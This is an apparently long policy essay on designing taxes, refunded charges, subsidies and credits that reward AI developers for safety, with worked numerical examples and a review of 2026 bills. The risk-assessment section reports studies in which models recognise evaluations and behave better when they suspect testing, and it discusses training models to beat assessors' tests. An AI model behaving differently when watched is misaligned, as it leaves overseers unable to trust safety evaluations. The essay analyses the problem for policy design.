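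A single team could also respond by making its own system safer. For the firm in the invented example, safety work means losing $2 billion and having a 25% chance at the prize instead of 30%. Under Naudé and Dimitri's tax, it would keep a share *f* of the prize. If the work raised its score from 0.7 to 0.9, the prize's expected value to the firm would rise from $420 billion to $450 billion, and it would do the work. If the score rose only to 0.8, the expected value would fall to $400 billion, and it would not do the work.

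A government might reasonably hesitate to raise a score by 0.2 for work that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The formula 1 − *f* doesn't help it decide, because *f* is an index, not an estimate of the harm that a corrective tax would be based on.

### Who measures friendliness, and who pays

Naudé and Dimitri have the government set *f* but don't say how it would calculate the number. *f* would have to combine very different things, such as the chance that an AGI escapes control and the chance that somebody misuses it. Developers may not know these chances themselves.

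Fairly small scoring errors could change which team wins. Suppose the unsafe team's AGI deserves a score of 0.6, which means a 40% tax and a coefficient of 1, so the safe team displaces it. If the government wrongly scores it at 0.7, the tax falls to 30%, the unsafe team's coefficient rises to 1.5 and the safe team stays out. If a team could gain 0.1 by doing well on a test, that would be much cheaper than becoming safe.

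Timing makes this harder because a team must decide how much to invest based on the score it expects, years before anyone can examine its finished AGI. A later government might be more lenient, especially if it wanted to use the AGI itself.

A government would also have to collect the tax after a company has built a technology that the paper describes as potentially world-dominating. A company with that much power might refuse to pay or bargain the rate down. If the AGI escaped human control, the company might have nothing to pay with, and there might be no government to pay. The tax rate is highest for the worst AGI, which is also the least likely to leave a government able to collect the tax.

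Doubts about collection weaken the tax even before AGI exists. If a team thinks the government has only a 50% chance of collecting, a 100% tax deters it no more than a 50% tax it was sure to pay. With the original numbers, its coefficient is 0.5, so it still invests and has a 10% chance of building AGI. A tax on the prize can stop this team only if the team thinks the chance of collection is at least 60%. A government could avoid this problem by charging developers earlier, while they are still ordinary companies with bank accounts and rented computers.

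The tax may not reach a team in another country. Suppose the original rival, with a coefficient of 2, is abroad. Once the tax at home exceeds 20%, the home team's coefficient falls below 2 and the foreign team takes over. It invests 2 and has a 25% chance of building AGI. Raising the tax to 40% or 60% has no further effect, so the tax can at most cut the chance of AGI from 30% to 25% and move its development abroad. If the foreign team is more careless, the world may be worse off.

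Naudé and Dimitri recognize that taxing AI would ultimately require international coordination, and they mention tax havens. They think the need isn't urgent because only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. Having so few countries involved makes an agreement easier to negotiate, but in a race for a single prize, one capable country outside the agreement is enough to undermine it.

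### What the authors and others did next

In their 2021 paper, Naudé and Dimitri turned to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and fixed the main weakness of the contest model. A company now chooses how ethical to make its product. It spends *C* on research and *ke* on reaching an ethical level *e*, where *k* is the cost of each unit. A more ethical proposal has a better chance, θ(e), of winning public funding. A funded company succeeds with probability π(C + ke). If it succeeds, it earns *R* from sales and a payment *p* from the government; if it fails, it gets a smaller payment *q*. Its expected profit is

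θ(e) × [π(C + ke)(R + p − q) + q − C − ke].

A product with no ethical merit has no chance of funding, so the company has a financial reason to care about ethics. In the paper's model, the size of the bonus for success, *p* − *q*, determines the company's total investment.

But in this formula, money spent on ethics raises the chance of technical success just as much as money spent on research. Taken literally, the model implies that the company should move its whole research budget into ethics, because it would lose nothing technically and improve its chance of funding. The model therefore leaves out the tradeoff between safety and technical progress that makes the problem hard.

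If *C* alone raised the chance of success, the company would have to weigh ethics against profit. The guaranteed payment *q* would then matter too, because it would make the contract more valuable and so give the company a reason to offer a higher ethical level.

The 2021 paper also gives some evidence that public purchasing changes what companies build. It cites a study of German companies in which government contracts for innovation were associated with €13 billion of extra sales of new products and services in 2012, while ordinary contracts had no detectable effect. Its examples of successful AI purchases include robots that disinfect hospitals and software that helps drivers avoid traffic jams. These examples show that governments can get companies to invent useful things, but checking whether an AGI is safe would be much harder than checking whether a robot has cleaned a hospital room.

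Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, again argue that public purchasing can give developers the incentive that ethical guidelines don't provide. The purchasing half of the original proposal has therefore been developed further than the tax.

Naudé later became more doubtful about the danger. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he called existential risk from AI "still science fiction", partly because he thought AI systems that maximize a fixed goal work only in narrow, simplified settings. He still wanted economists to study the risk. The logic of the contest model holds despite his doubts, because it predicts what teams would do if they believed in the prize. His doubts did weaken the case for acting soon in 2022, but four years later Anthropic was warning its own investors about models that escape human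 control.

Few other researchers seem to have engaged with the contest model. The economics index IDEAS lists only one work that cites the 2018 version, a review of collective action on AI by de Neufville and Baum (2021). The index misses many citations, particularly from outside economics, so the true number is probably higher. A useful next step would be to add the friendliness tax to a model like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', where firms choose between speed and safety, and test whether the tax leads firms to build safer systems or only to build them more slowly.

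## Designing a tax that rewards safety

A tax gives a developer a reason to make its system safer only if doing so lowers the tax bill. Most of the AI taxes that politicians proposed in 2026 don't work this way, because they have other purposes. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate jumped to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what a tax should achieve. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list three possible aims: discouraging harm, sharing out AI's costs and gains, and paying for regulators. They argue that a tax meant to discourage harm needs a base that tracks the harm closely and that the taxpayer can still reduce.

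### Choosing what to charge

A tax on profit doesn't change a firm's decision about safety. If the government taxes profit at 50% and the firm in the invented example can deduct its safety work, the work costs $5 billion after tax instead of $10 billion, and is worth $4 billion to the firm instead of $8 billion. The firm still won't do it, and the same holds at any rate below 100%. There is also little profit to tax at the moment. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make losses and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

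A tax on exceptional profits could at least slow a race. In the race version of the example, the firm is $102 billion short, mostly because the safety work lowers its chance of winning the prize. If the government takes half the prize, that lost chance is worth $50 billion instead of $100 billion. The shortfall drops only to $55 billion, because the firm is also worth less and so has less to lose from an accident. Taking the whole prize would still leave the firm $8 billion short. Faivre and Cen suggest windfall taxes for the risks of large models, but accept that such taxes don't price the harm at the margin. Naudé and Dimitri's friendliness tax is meant to solve this by lowering the rate for a better system.

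Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes, and developers often charge for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on them at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a developer that bills $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. Developers could cheat by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, hiding the tokens a model uses to reason, or secretly substituting a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose an audit in three stages:

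1. The cloud company that runs the model checks the developer's reported token count against its own records.
2. If it can't verify the count, the developer pays on the average count for that type of model. Norway has used a similar method against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model produces its output.

Nobody can yet do the first two stages reliably, so for now every audit would have to go to the third. The first stage also has no independent check when the developer owns the cloud company.

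Tokens would be a poor base for a safety tax even if audits were perfect. A model that reasons about whether a request is dangerous before answering uses more tokens, so its developer could owe more for being careful. The tax would also miss models that a developer uses only internally. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Since firms are the main buyers of AI, a lot of what developers sell would go untaxed.

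The exemption makes sense for their purpose, which is to protect government revenue. They take it from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, who argue in *Public finance in the age of AI* that AI may erode both of the main things governments tax, labor income and human consumption. As Irwin and colleagues report it, the most that a government can raise from taxes on labor, as a share of the economy, is

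(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. With ε = 1, chosen for illustration, the maximum falls from 37.5% to about 17% as α rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost money mainly by taxing consumption. In a later stage, when AGI systems themselves produce and consume most resources, governments might tax what those systems accumulate. Their summary for Brookings stresses the need to separate final services from productive investment, so that the tax doesn't discourage investment. But a developer training its next model is making a productive investment, and that is where much of the danger comes from. A tax designed to leave development alone can't do much to make it safer.

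Taxes on use may also fail to make firms adopt a new technology at the right pace. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might turn out to be dangerous. People learn about the danger over time, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Firms that ignore some of the damage adopt it at the wrong pace. A tax on use that is the same in every sector helps, but generally isn't enough to correct this.

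Suppose an AI tutor saves a school $10 an hour and does $1 of harm to outsiders, while an AI that runs a power station also saves $10 an hour but does $15 of expected harm. A uniform tax below $10 an hour stops neither, and one above $10 stops both. Only a tax that depends on the harm stops the use of AI at the power station and keeps the tutor.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. A tax on it would cover models that developers never sell, and Irwin and colleagues concede that it may be easier to audit than a token tax. They object that if a developer finds a way to do the same work with half the calculation, its tax halves even though the model replaces just as much human labor. The objection also applies to safety, since a model isn't half as dangerous because it took half the calculation to build. A compute tax could still reduce risk by slowing all developers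 down, as the common speed limit does in Gan's race model. But safety training also uses compute, so making a model safer would increase the developer's tax. Exempting safety work would encourage developers to relabel ordinary research as safety work, and Anthropic's reported 6% share for safety work would probably rise quickly.

A charge on reported incidents falls when a system causes fewer incidents, but also when the developer reports fewer of them. To keep developers reporting, the government would have to charge more for incidents it discovers itself. If it discovers 30% of unreported incidents, the charge for each one it discovers has to be more than 3.3 times the charge for a reported one. Incidents are probably a good tax base for frequent, small harms, but they are a poor one for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

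That leaves assessed risk, the probability of serious harm that an outside body assigns to a system.

| Base | Does the bill fall when the system becomes safer? | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | No | Only if the use later brings in profit |
| Tokens sold | No, and safety checks can raise it | No |
| Training compute | No, and safety training raises it | Yes, for training |
| Reported incidents | Yes, but also when the firm hides incidents | Yes, if the law requires reports |
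| Assessed risk | Yes, if the assessor can see the difference | Yes, if the assessor has access |

### What lawmakers have proposed

Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes covers data centers, chips, data, AI products, automation and general tax reform. Their aims include making companies pay their share, protecting communities near data centers, discouraging layoffs and limiting concentrated power, but none of the taxes is based on how dangerous an AI system is.

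The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in August 2026, is the most developed token tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that while unemployment is 5% or less, a large AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates rise with unemployment. Casar said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that charging the higher amount prevents companies from cutting their bills by redefining a token. If all of Anthropic's revenue counted as AI revenue, the 3% rate would have cost it about $510 million for July to September 2026.

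The money would pay for jobs in building, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). A developer that made its model safer would owe as much as before, and it would owe more if the safer model sold better. This makes sense given the bill's purpose. If a perfectly safe AI put millions of people out of work, the government would need money to help them, and a safety tax would bring in less as systems became safer. Casar also sensibly avoids relying on profits, because layoffs might come before AI companies make any (Common Dreams, *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*).

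Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), from June 2026, would take a 50% stake in AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million a year, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The text published by Sanders' office cites industry support for a fund that would help ensure AI "is developed safely". But taking half the shares works like the 50% profit tax above, since it halves both the cost and the benefit of safety work to the other owners. Any improvement in safety would have to come from the government's votes and board seats.

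Several other proposals concern electricity. Representative Andrea Salinas' bill (H.R. 10102) would charge data centers of more than 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed adding an excise tax on data centers and reducing their tax benefits. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen think is the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. In Britain, a think tank has suggested taxing AI tokens to help fill a gap in the public finances, according to McElroy's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026).

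Casar's bill went to two House committees, according to the U.S. Congress record. Common Dreams called such laws a long shot while Republicans control the federal government. On November 18, Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026) described the policy debates as only "beginning to take shape". Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

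Critics oppose the whole approach. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, advises against designing taxes for outlandish scenarios and prefers a general shift towards taxing consumption. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing compute could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. These are strong objections to a tax meant only to raise money, because governments can raise it in less damaging ways. They are weaker against a corrective tax, which is meant to discourage something. A harder objection to answer comes from an expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, who says a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base. He was talking about tokens, and risk is much harder to identify.

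### How high the charge should be

An accident in the invented example does $4.2 trillion of harm beyond the $800 billion that the firm can lose, so the corrective charge is

assessed risk × $4.2 trillion.

At a 2% risk, the firm owes $84 billion in tax. The safety work costs $10 billion and cuts the risk to 1%, which lowers the tax to $42 billion. The firm saves $42 billion in tax and $8 billion in its own expected losses. This total gain of $50 billion equals society's gain and exceeds the cost of the work, so the firm does it.

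The charge also leads the firm to make the right decision about whether to build the model at all. Suppose again that the model would earn the firm $30 billion and benefit nobody else. After the cost of the safety work, an expected accident loss of $8 billion and a $42 billion charge, building the model would leave the firm $30 billion worse off. Society would lose the same amount, so the firm is right not to build it.

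Even if the government set the multiplier well below $4.2 trillion, the tax would still get the cheapest safety work done. This firm needs only another $2 billion to justify the work, so a multiplier of just over $200 billion would be enough. Its tax bill would be about $4 billion before the work and $2 billion after it. At a tenth of the full rate, the firm would do any work that cuts the risk by one percentage point and costs less than $12.2 billion. The full rate would raise that limit to $50 billion.

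Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic risk inherently speculative. The government could respond by averaging its estimates. If it thinks that harms of $1 trillion and $9 trillion are equally likely, the uncovered harm is $0.2 trillion or $8.2 trillion, which averages $4.2 trillion. But the average depends heavily on the worst case. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would count as $80,000 trillion, so a 1% chance that the accident kills everyone would add $800 trillion to the multiplier. If the firm's risk of causing the accident were 1%, it would then owe $8 trillion, ten times what it is worth. A tax that no firm can pay has the same effect as a ban, and a government that wants a ban should say so openly.

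The race also increases the required charge. To close the $102 billion gap with a one-percentage-point fall in risk, the multiplier must exceed $10.2 trillion, more than twice the total harm. Even after doing the safety work, the firm would owe at least $102 billion, about two years of OpenAI's recent revenue.

Even with a tax on every developer, each firm still decides whether to do safety work, and a firm that skips it while its rivals do it moves ahead. The tax has to outweigh that advantage, which a delay shared by all firms would remove.

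### Who assesses the risk

An assessor would have to combine evidence on what the model can do, how easily attackers can get round its guardrails, how well the company protects it from theft, and what it does in internal use. Faivre and Cen report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, could spend up to $10 million in the 2026 financial year. That is about one eight-thousandth of the $84 billion at stake in the example. They suggest using AI tax revenue to pay for oversight, much as fees from tobacco companies help fund tobacco regulation. Oversight would cost little relative to the charge. Developers shouldn't choose their own assessors, since an assessor who needs their business has a reason to give low risk estimates.

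Random assessment errors needn't ruin the incentive if they average out, but an assessor that misses most improvements is a bigger problem. At the $4.2 trillion rate, the firm does the safety work if the assessor detects more than about 5% of the true reduction in risk, because the firm needs to save only $2 billion. In the race version, at just over $10.2 trillion, the assessor has to detect essentially all of the reduction.

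Suppose the firm can instead spend $1 billion training the model to do well on the kinds of test the assessor is likely to use. This lowers the assessed risk from 2% to 1% but leaves the true risk unchanged. At the $4.2 trillion rate, it saves the firm $42 billion in tax, for a net gain of $41 billion. Real safety work has a net gain of $40 billion, so the firm chooses the test preparation and the government loses $42 billion in revenue.

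In the simple version, auditors could fairly easily make the real safety work more profitable than test preparation. If a firm that is caught has to repay the $42 billion, the chance of being caught only needs to exceed 2.4%. In the race version, the real work only just breaks even, while test preparation yields about $101 billion and causes no delay. If repayment were the only penalty, auditors would have to catch the firm about 99% of the time. An extra fine of $300 billion would lower this to about 25%, but the firm would have to be fined before a catastrophe bankrupts it.

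Faivre and Cen raise the same worry about tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, since firms may pass the test without reducing the underlying risk much. With AI, this can happen even if the developer is honest, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

Needham and colleagues tested this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that it misbehaved more often in some tests when researchers suppressed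 its internal signs of suspecting a test.

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and the researchers found that this reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement was therefore probably real, and some occurred because the model believed it was being tested. A tax based on those tests would have rewarded both equally.

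The problem persisted in 2026. Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its February release but declined to give a formal assessment. Its reason was that the model so often said it thought it was being tested that the results would have shown little about its alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The tax office therefore needs a rule for what to charge when an expert assessor can't reach a conclusion.

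A government could make test preparation less profitable by basing part of the assessment on records of real use, where the model is less likely to behave as though it is being tested. It could also hold back part of the tax saving for several years and pay it out only if later evidence supports the low score. A developer that expects better tests in three years then gains less from beating this year's. Both measures help more with faults that appear in ordinary use than with a fault that appears only once.

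### Giving the money back

A refunded charge returns its proceeds to the firms that pay it, under a rule that favors the safer ones. Sweden introduced one in 1992 for nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns and which cause acid rain and harm people's lungs. Large plants paid 40 kronor for each kilogram they emitted. The government kept less than 1% for administration and returned the rest to the same plants in proportion to the useful energy they produced. The charge therefore moved money from plants that emitted more than average per unit of energy to plants that emitted less.

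Sterner and Höglund Isaksson (2006) describe the scheme in *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience of NOx abatement*. Measuring emissions was expensive, so Sweden at first charged only the larger plants. A high tax without a refund would have put them at a disadvantage against smaller competitors, so the refund made a high rate politically possible. Emissions per unit of energy fell by roughly half over the first fifteen years. Total emissions fell less because the plants produced more energy. The plants also had to meet emission limits in their permits, so the charge was not the only cause of the reduction.

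Plants that didn't measure their emissions paid as if those emissions were high, so most installed meters. The same rule would suit a tax on AI. A developer that refused access, or whose model the assessor couldn't judge, would pay as if its risk were high, say 4%. This would give it a strong reason to help the assessor find better evidence.

In the race version of the example, suppose four equally large firms pay the charge and share the proceeds equally. A firm that cuts its risk by one point pays less, but it also shrinks the pot, and it loses a quarter of that shrinkage through its own refund. For a firm with a share σ of the refunds and a multiplier M, the incentive is therefore

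M × (1 − σ) × the fall in risk.

With four firms, the multiplier has to rise from $10.2 trillion to $13.6 trillion. If all four do the safety work, each pays $136 billion and gets $136 billion back. If one skips it, that firm pays $272 billion, and the total collected rises to $680 billion. Each firm then gets $170 billion back. The firm that skipped the work has a net tax bill of $102 billion, which cancels what it gained by skipping, and the other three each receive $34 billion more than they paid.

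Sweden's scheme covered hundreds of plants, so a typical plant received a tiny share of the refunds and kept nearly the full incentive. Frontier AI has only a few large developers. A developer that received half the refunds would keep only half the incentive.

A full refund has another drawback. Once all four firms have done the work, none pays anything, although each still has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The charge therefore no longer discourages anyone from building a model that isn't worth its risk. To avoid this, a government could keep the proceeds from the corrective charge of $4.2 trillion times risk and add a refunded charge of $8 trillion times risk. Skipping the work would still cost a firm $102 billion, with $42 billion from the first charge and $60 billion from the second. A firm that did the work would pay $42 billion overall, which is the expected harm it can't cover.

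The rule for dividing the refund also affects how firms behave. Sweden sensibly based refunds on energy production because people want energy. Refunds in proportion to compute would pay developers to use more of it, and equal refunds for each firm would encourage companies to split in two. Shares based on sales before the law was proposed would avoid both problems, but newcomers would get nothing. In the United States, the refund might also make the law harder to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but that process is meant for measures that change the budget, and a fully refunded charge would barely change it.

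### Developers and models that are hard to reach

Developers can avoid a domestic tax on training by training abroad. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on data centers encourage companies to shift computing to places with lower taxes, and that taxes on consumption are harder to escape by relocating. Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens where the customer is, partly so that countries without AI companies also get revenue. A charge on assessed risk could likewise apply to every developer that sells in a country, wherever the developer trains its models.

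A foreign developer would leave the market if the charge exceeded its profit there. If a country's customers are worth $15 billion to the invented firm, the country can supply the missing $2 billion in the simple version, but not the $102 billion in the race version. A group of countries with a larger combined market might be able to. Irwin and colleagues recommend such a group for another reason. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and a large bloc can resist such threats better than one country can. The charge would still not affect a developer that sells nothing in those countries and uses its models only at home.

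Any tax on sales is hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Irwin and colleagues admit that a company running such a model on its own computers could avoid their token tax, and they suggest registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware. Casar's bill would tax a company that deploys an open-weight model to cut its workforce costs, which makes sense for a tax about jobs. For a safety tax, the moment of release matters most, because the developer can't recall the model afterwards. The assessor would have to assume that some users will remove the guardrails, so a model would usually get a higher risk score if released openly than if offered as a service the developer controls. Many developers of open models earn little from them and couldn't pay even a modest charge, so some useful and fairly safe models would stay closed.

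Developers would try to pass the charge on to customers. Faivre and Cen point out that this can help, since higher prices reduce demand for the harmful product. Suppose two rivals each sell $100 billion of services per development cycle and pass on the entire unrefunded charge. The one with a 1% risk has to raise its prices by 42%, and the one with a 2% risk by 84%. Customers who don't know which system is safer can still see which is cheaper. This partly solves the problem of hidden quality, provided the assessor is right about the risks. Higher prices also exclude some customers, and Irwin and colleagues expect those already at the limit of their budgets to go first.

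## Subsidies, tax credits and prizes for safety work

Governments can also pay developers to make systems safer. The hypothetical firm's safety work costs $10 billion but is worth only $8 billion to the firm, so a subsidy of just over $2 billion would persuade it to do the work. A charge on assessed risk would have the same effect and raise money, whereas subsidies need public funds, as Tsoy points out.

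### When to pay instead of charging

Paying for safety work is more effective than charging for risk when the work produces knowledge that every developer can use. Under the full corrective charge, the firm would spend up to $50 billion on a method that cuts its own risk by one percentage point. If three rivals could copy the method, it would be worth $200 billion to society. If it cost $100 billion, it would be well worth developing, but no developer would pay for it alone.

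A subsidy also helps when nobody can reliably estimate the risk but an inspector can check the work. Suppose a developer secures its computers so that thieves can't steal its model. No assessor can say with much confidence whether this lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points or by a full point, but an inspector can check that the security measures are in place.

A government can also pay a developer it can't tax. A foreign company that sells nothing in a country owes no tax there, but it might accept a grant, and it can use a published safety method for free. Even a tax on domestic developers may be politically impossible. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) argues that American politicians see rules on developers as a handicap in a race against China. Tax incentives avoid this objection because they can make safety research profitable without making capability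 research unprofitable.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives another argument for rewards. In its model, careless developers move faster than careful ones but may lose everything in a disaster. Rewarding careful developers speeds up development and keeps it safe in several scenarios, while punishing careless ones can slow innovation too much. But a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that causes it, so the model is a poor guide to accidents that mostly harm outsiders. For example, it treats carelessness as the better choice for society if a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast and has less than a one-in-three chance of disaster.

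A subsidy's main weakness is that it doesn't discourage anyone from building a dangerous model. Suppose again that the model would earn the firm $30 billion and benefit nobody else. With a $2 billion subsidy, the firm does the safety work and builds the model, even though $50 billion of expected harm remains. The corrective charge would have stopped the firm from building it.

### Two billion dollars or a hundred

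In the race version of the example, the subsidy has to exceed $102 billion. Most of this money only makes up for what rivals would gain, so it isn't itself a loss to society. But the taxes that fund it discourage work and investment. If raising each dollar costs the economy an extra 25 cents, a $102 billion subsidy costs it $25.5 billion. The safety work is worth $38 billion to society after subtracting the cost of a short delay, or $20 billion if AGI is worth ten times the prize. The subsidy is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not the second.

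The government could probably afford the subsidy, which would be about a third of 1% of GDP. Jones calculates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. However, the subsidy would get only one developer to do one piece of work.

A much cheaper option is to pay developers only if they all take part. Suppose the government offers four developers just over $2 billion each, on condition that all four do the work and accept the same delay. None of them would lose ground to the others, so just over $8 billion in total would be enough. If one openly refuses, the others can stop too. The arrangement fails if a developer can secretly skip the work, because it would keep the subsidy and gain another $102 billion by getting ahead.

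### Grants to outside researchers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called The Alignment Project for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The fund started in 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's grant listing. By August 2026 it had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's page on the fund. The fund can also give researchers computing power.

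OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, and Canadian and Australian government bodies also support it. The fund is a small example of developers sharing the cost of knowledge they can all use.

More than 800 applicants competed for the grants, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, so about one in 13 succeeded. This suggests that a larger fund could find more projects to support, but the figures don't show how good the rejected proposals were. The government had promised a second round, but the institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A separate British programme gave about £4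 million to 20 projects on how AI affects systems such as healthcare and energy, according to Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*.

The institute announced its first alignment grants in February 2026, so it is too early to judge their results. The grants, worth £27 million (about $36 million), are small compared with what developers spend. Anthropic reported a 6% share for safety work in one week in July. If that share held for the $5.93 billion of computing it used for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, safety work accounted for roughly $350 million of it.

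Grants for safety research can fail if the researchers can't study the most capable models, which belong to private companies. Even if the research succeeds, a published method makes nothing safer until developers use it, and developers may respond by taking more risk. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) lets users explore this problem, starting from a breakthrough that every company knows about.

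In Gan's main case, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change their behavior. But the safer technology leads them to race faster, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit. If this is roughly right, grants for safety research are still worthwhile, but a government should expect to lose about a quarter to a third of their effect.

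A free safety method can even make society worse off. Suppose the invented firm could earn $15 billion from a model that benefits nobody else. At a 2% risk of an accident, the firm's expected loss is $16 billion, so it doesn't build the model. A free method that cuts the risk to 1% lowers this loss to $8 billion, and the firm goes ahead. The expected harm is then $50 billion, far more than the $15 billion the model earns. A charge on the remaining risk would prevent this, so there is good reason to combine grants with a charge.

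Some safety research also makes models more capable, so developers already have good commercial reasons to do it. Training models on people's ratings, for example, made them more capable, and it may also have made developers more comfortable releasing powerful models. Grants are probably better spent on research that no developer could sell, such as ways to detect a model that deceives its testers, though this research may also turn out to have commercial uses.

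### Tax credits and relabelled work

A tax credit pays a fixed share of whatever a developer spends on safety. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25% credit, set out in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before;
- publish the findings, except where security requires secrecy;
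- maintain a public policy on how it handles risk.

The credit would expire after ten years. The group planned to press Republicans to include it in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Eyal-Cohen and Arbel were still arguing for a safety research credit in 2026. They also proposed incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programmes. They modelled their credit on the US credit for research on drugs for rare diseases, according to TaxProf Blog's review of an earlier draft.

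A 25% credit would give the invented firm $2.5 billion for its $10 billion of safety work, enough to cover the $2 billion shortfall. But in Haykel's example in *The Case For AI Security Tax Incentives & How They Could Work*, a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research gets $10 million of income free of tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this saves it $2.1 million, whereas a 25% credit would save it $10 million. On the same terms, the invented firm would save only $525 million and wouldn't do the work. A developer that makes a loss would save nothing, though Haykel suggests the government could pay such companies in cash or let them sell their credits.

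In a race, even a very generous tax credit fails. A credit covering all $10 billion of the firm's safety spending would still leave it $92 billion short, because most of the cost of the work comes from delay, which isn't recorded as safety spending.

The proposal also defines safety research too broadly. Its eight qualifying areas include fairness, transparency, data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", and a developer could plausibly count work on making its chatbot a better office assistant under the last. American companies can already claim a general research credit of up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. A more generous credit for safety would give them a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research.

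Relabelling does more harm if the credit is capped. Without a cap, the invented firm would collect $2.5 billion by relabelling $10 billion of ordinary research, and another $2.5 billion by doing the real safety work. The government would waste money but get the work. With a cap of $2.5 billion, the firm would gain $2.5 billion by relabelling and only $0.5 billion by doing the real work, so it would relabel instead. If repayment were the only penalty, auditors would have to catch relabelling more than 80% of the time to make the real work more profitable. Publication makes relabelling easier to catch, because outside experts can read the research and complain.

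Credits also pay for work that developers would have done anyway. If the firm already spends $6 billion on safety because customers want it, a credit on all its safety spending costs $4 billion, of which $1.5 billion buys no additional safety work. Requiring companies to spend more than they did last year is meant to avoid this. But as Haykel describes it, the credit seems to cover all qualifying spending once the total rises, so a tiny increase could earn a large payment.

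Crediting only increases in safety spending would save money, but a company could then earn credits by spending nothing one year and double its usual amount the next. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would still be a weak test for companies that grow as fast as frontier developers. Anthropic's revenue rose nearly twelvefold in 2025. A developer whose budget grew at that rate could halve safety's share of it and still spend far more on safety than the year before. A requirement to raise safety's share of all research spending would be harder to meet by growth alone, although it would give companies more reason to relabel other research as safety work.

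### Cheap computing power

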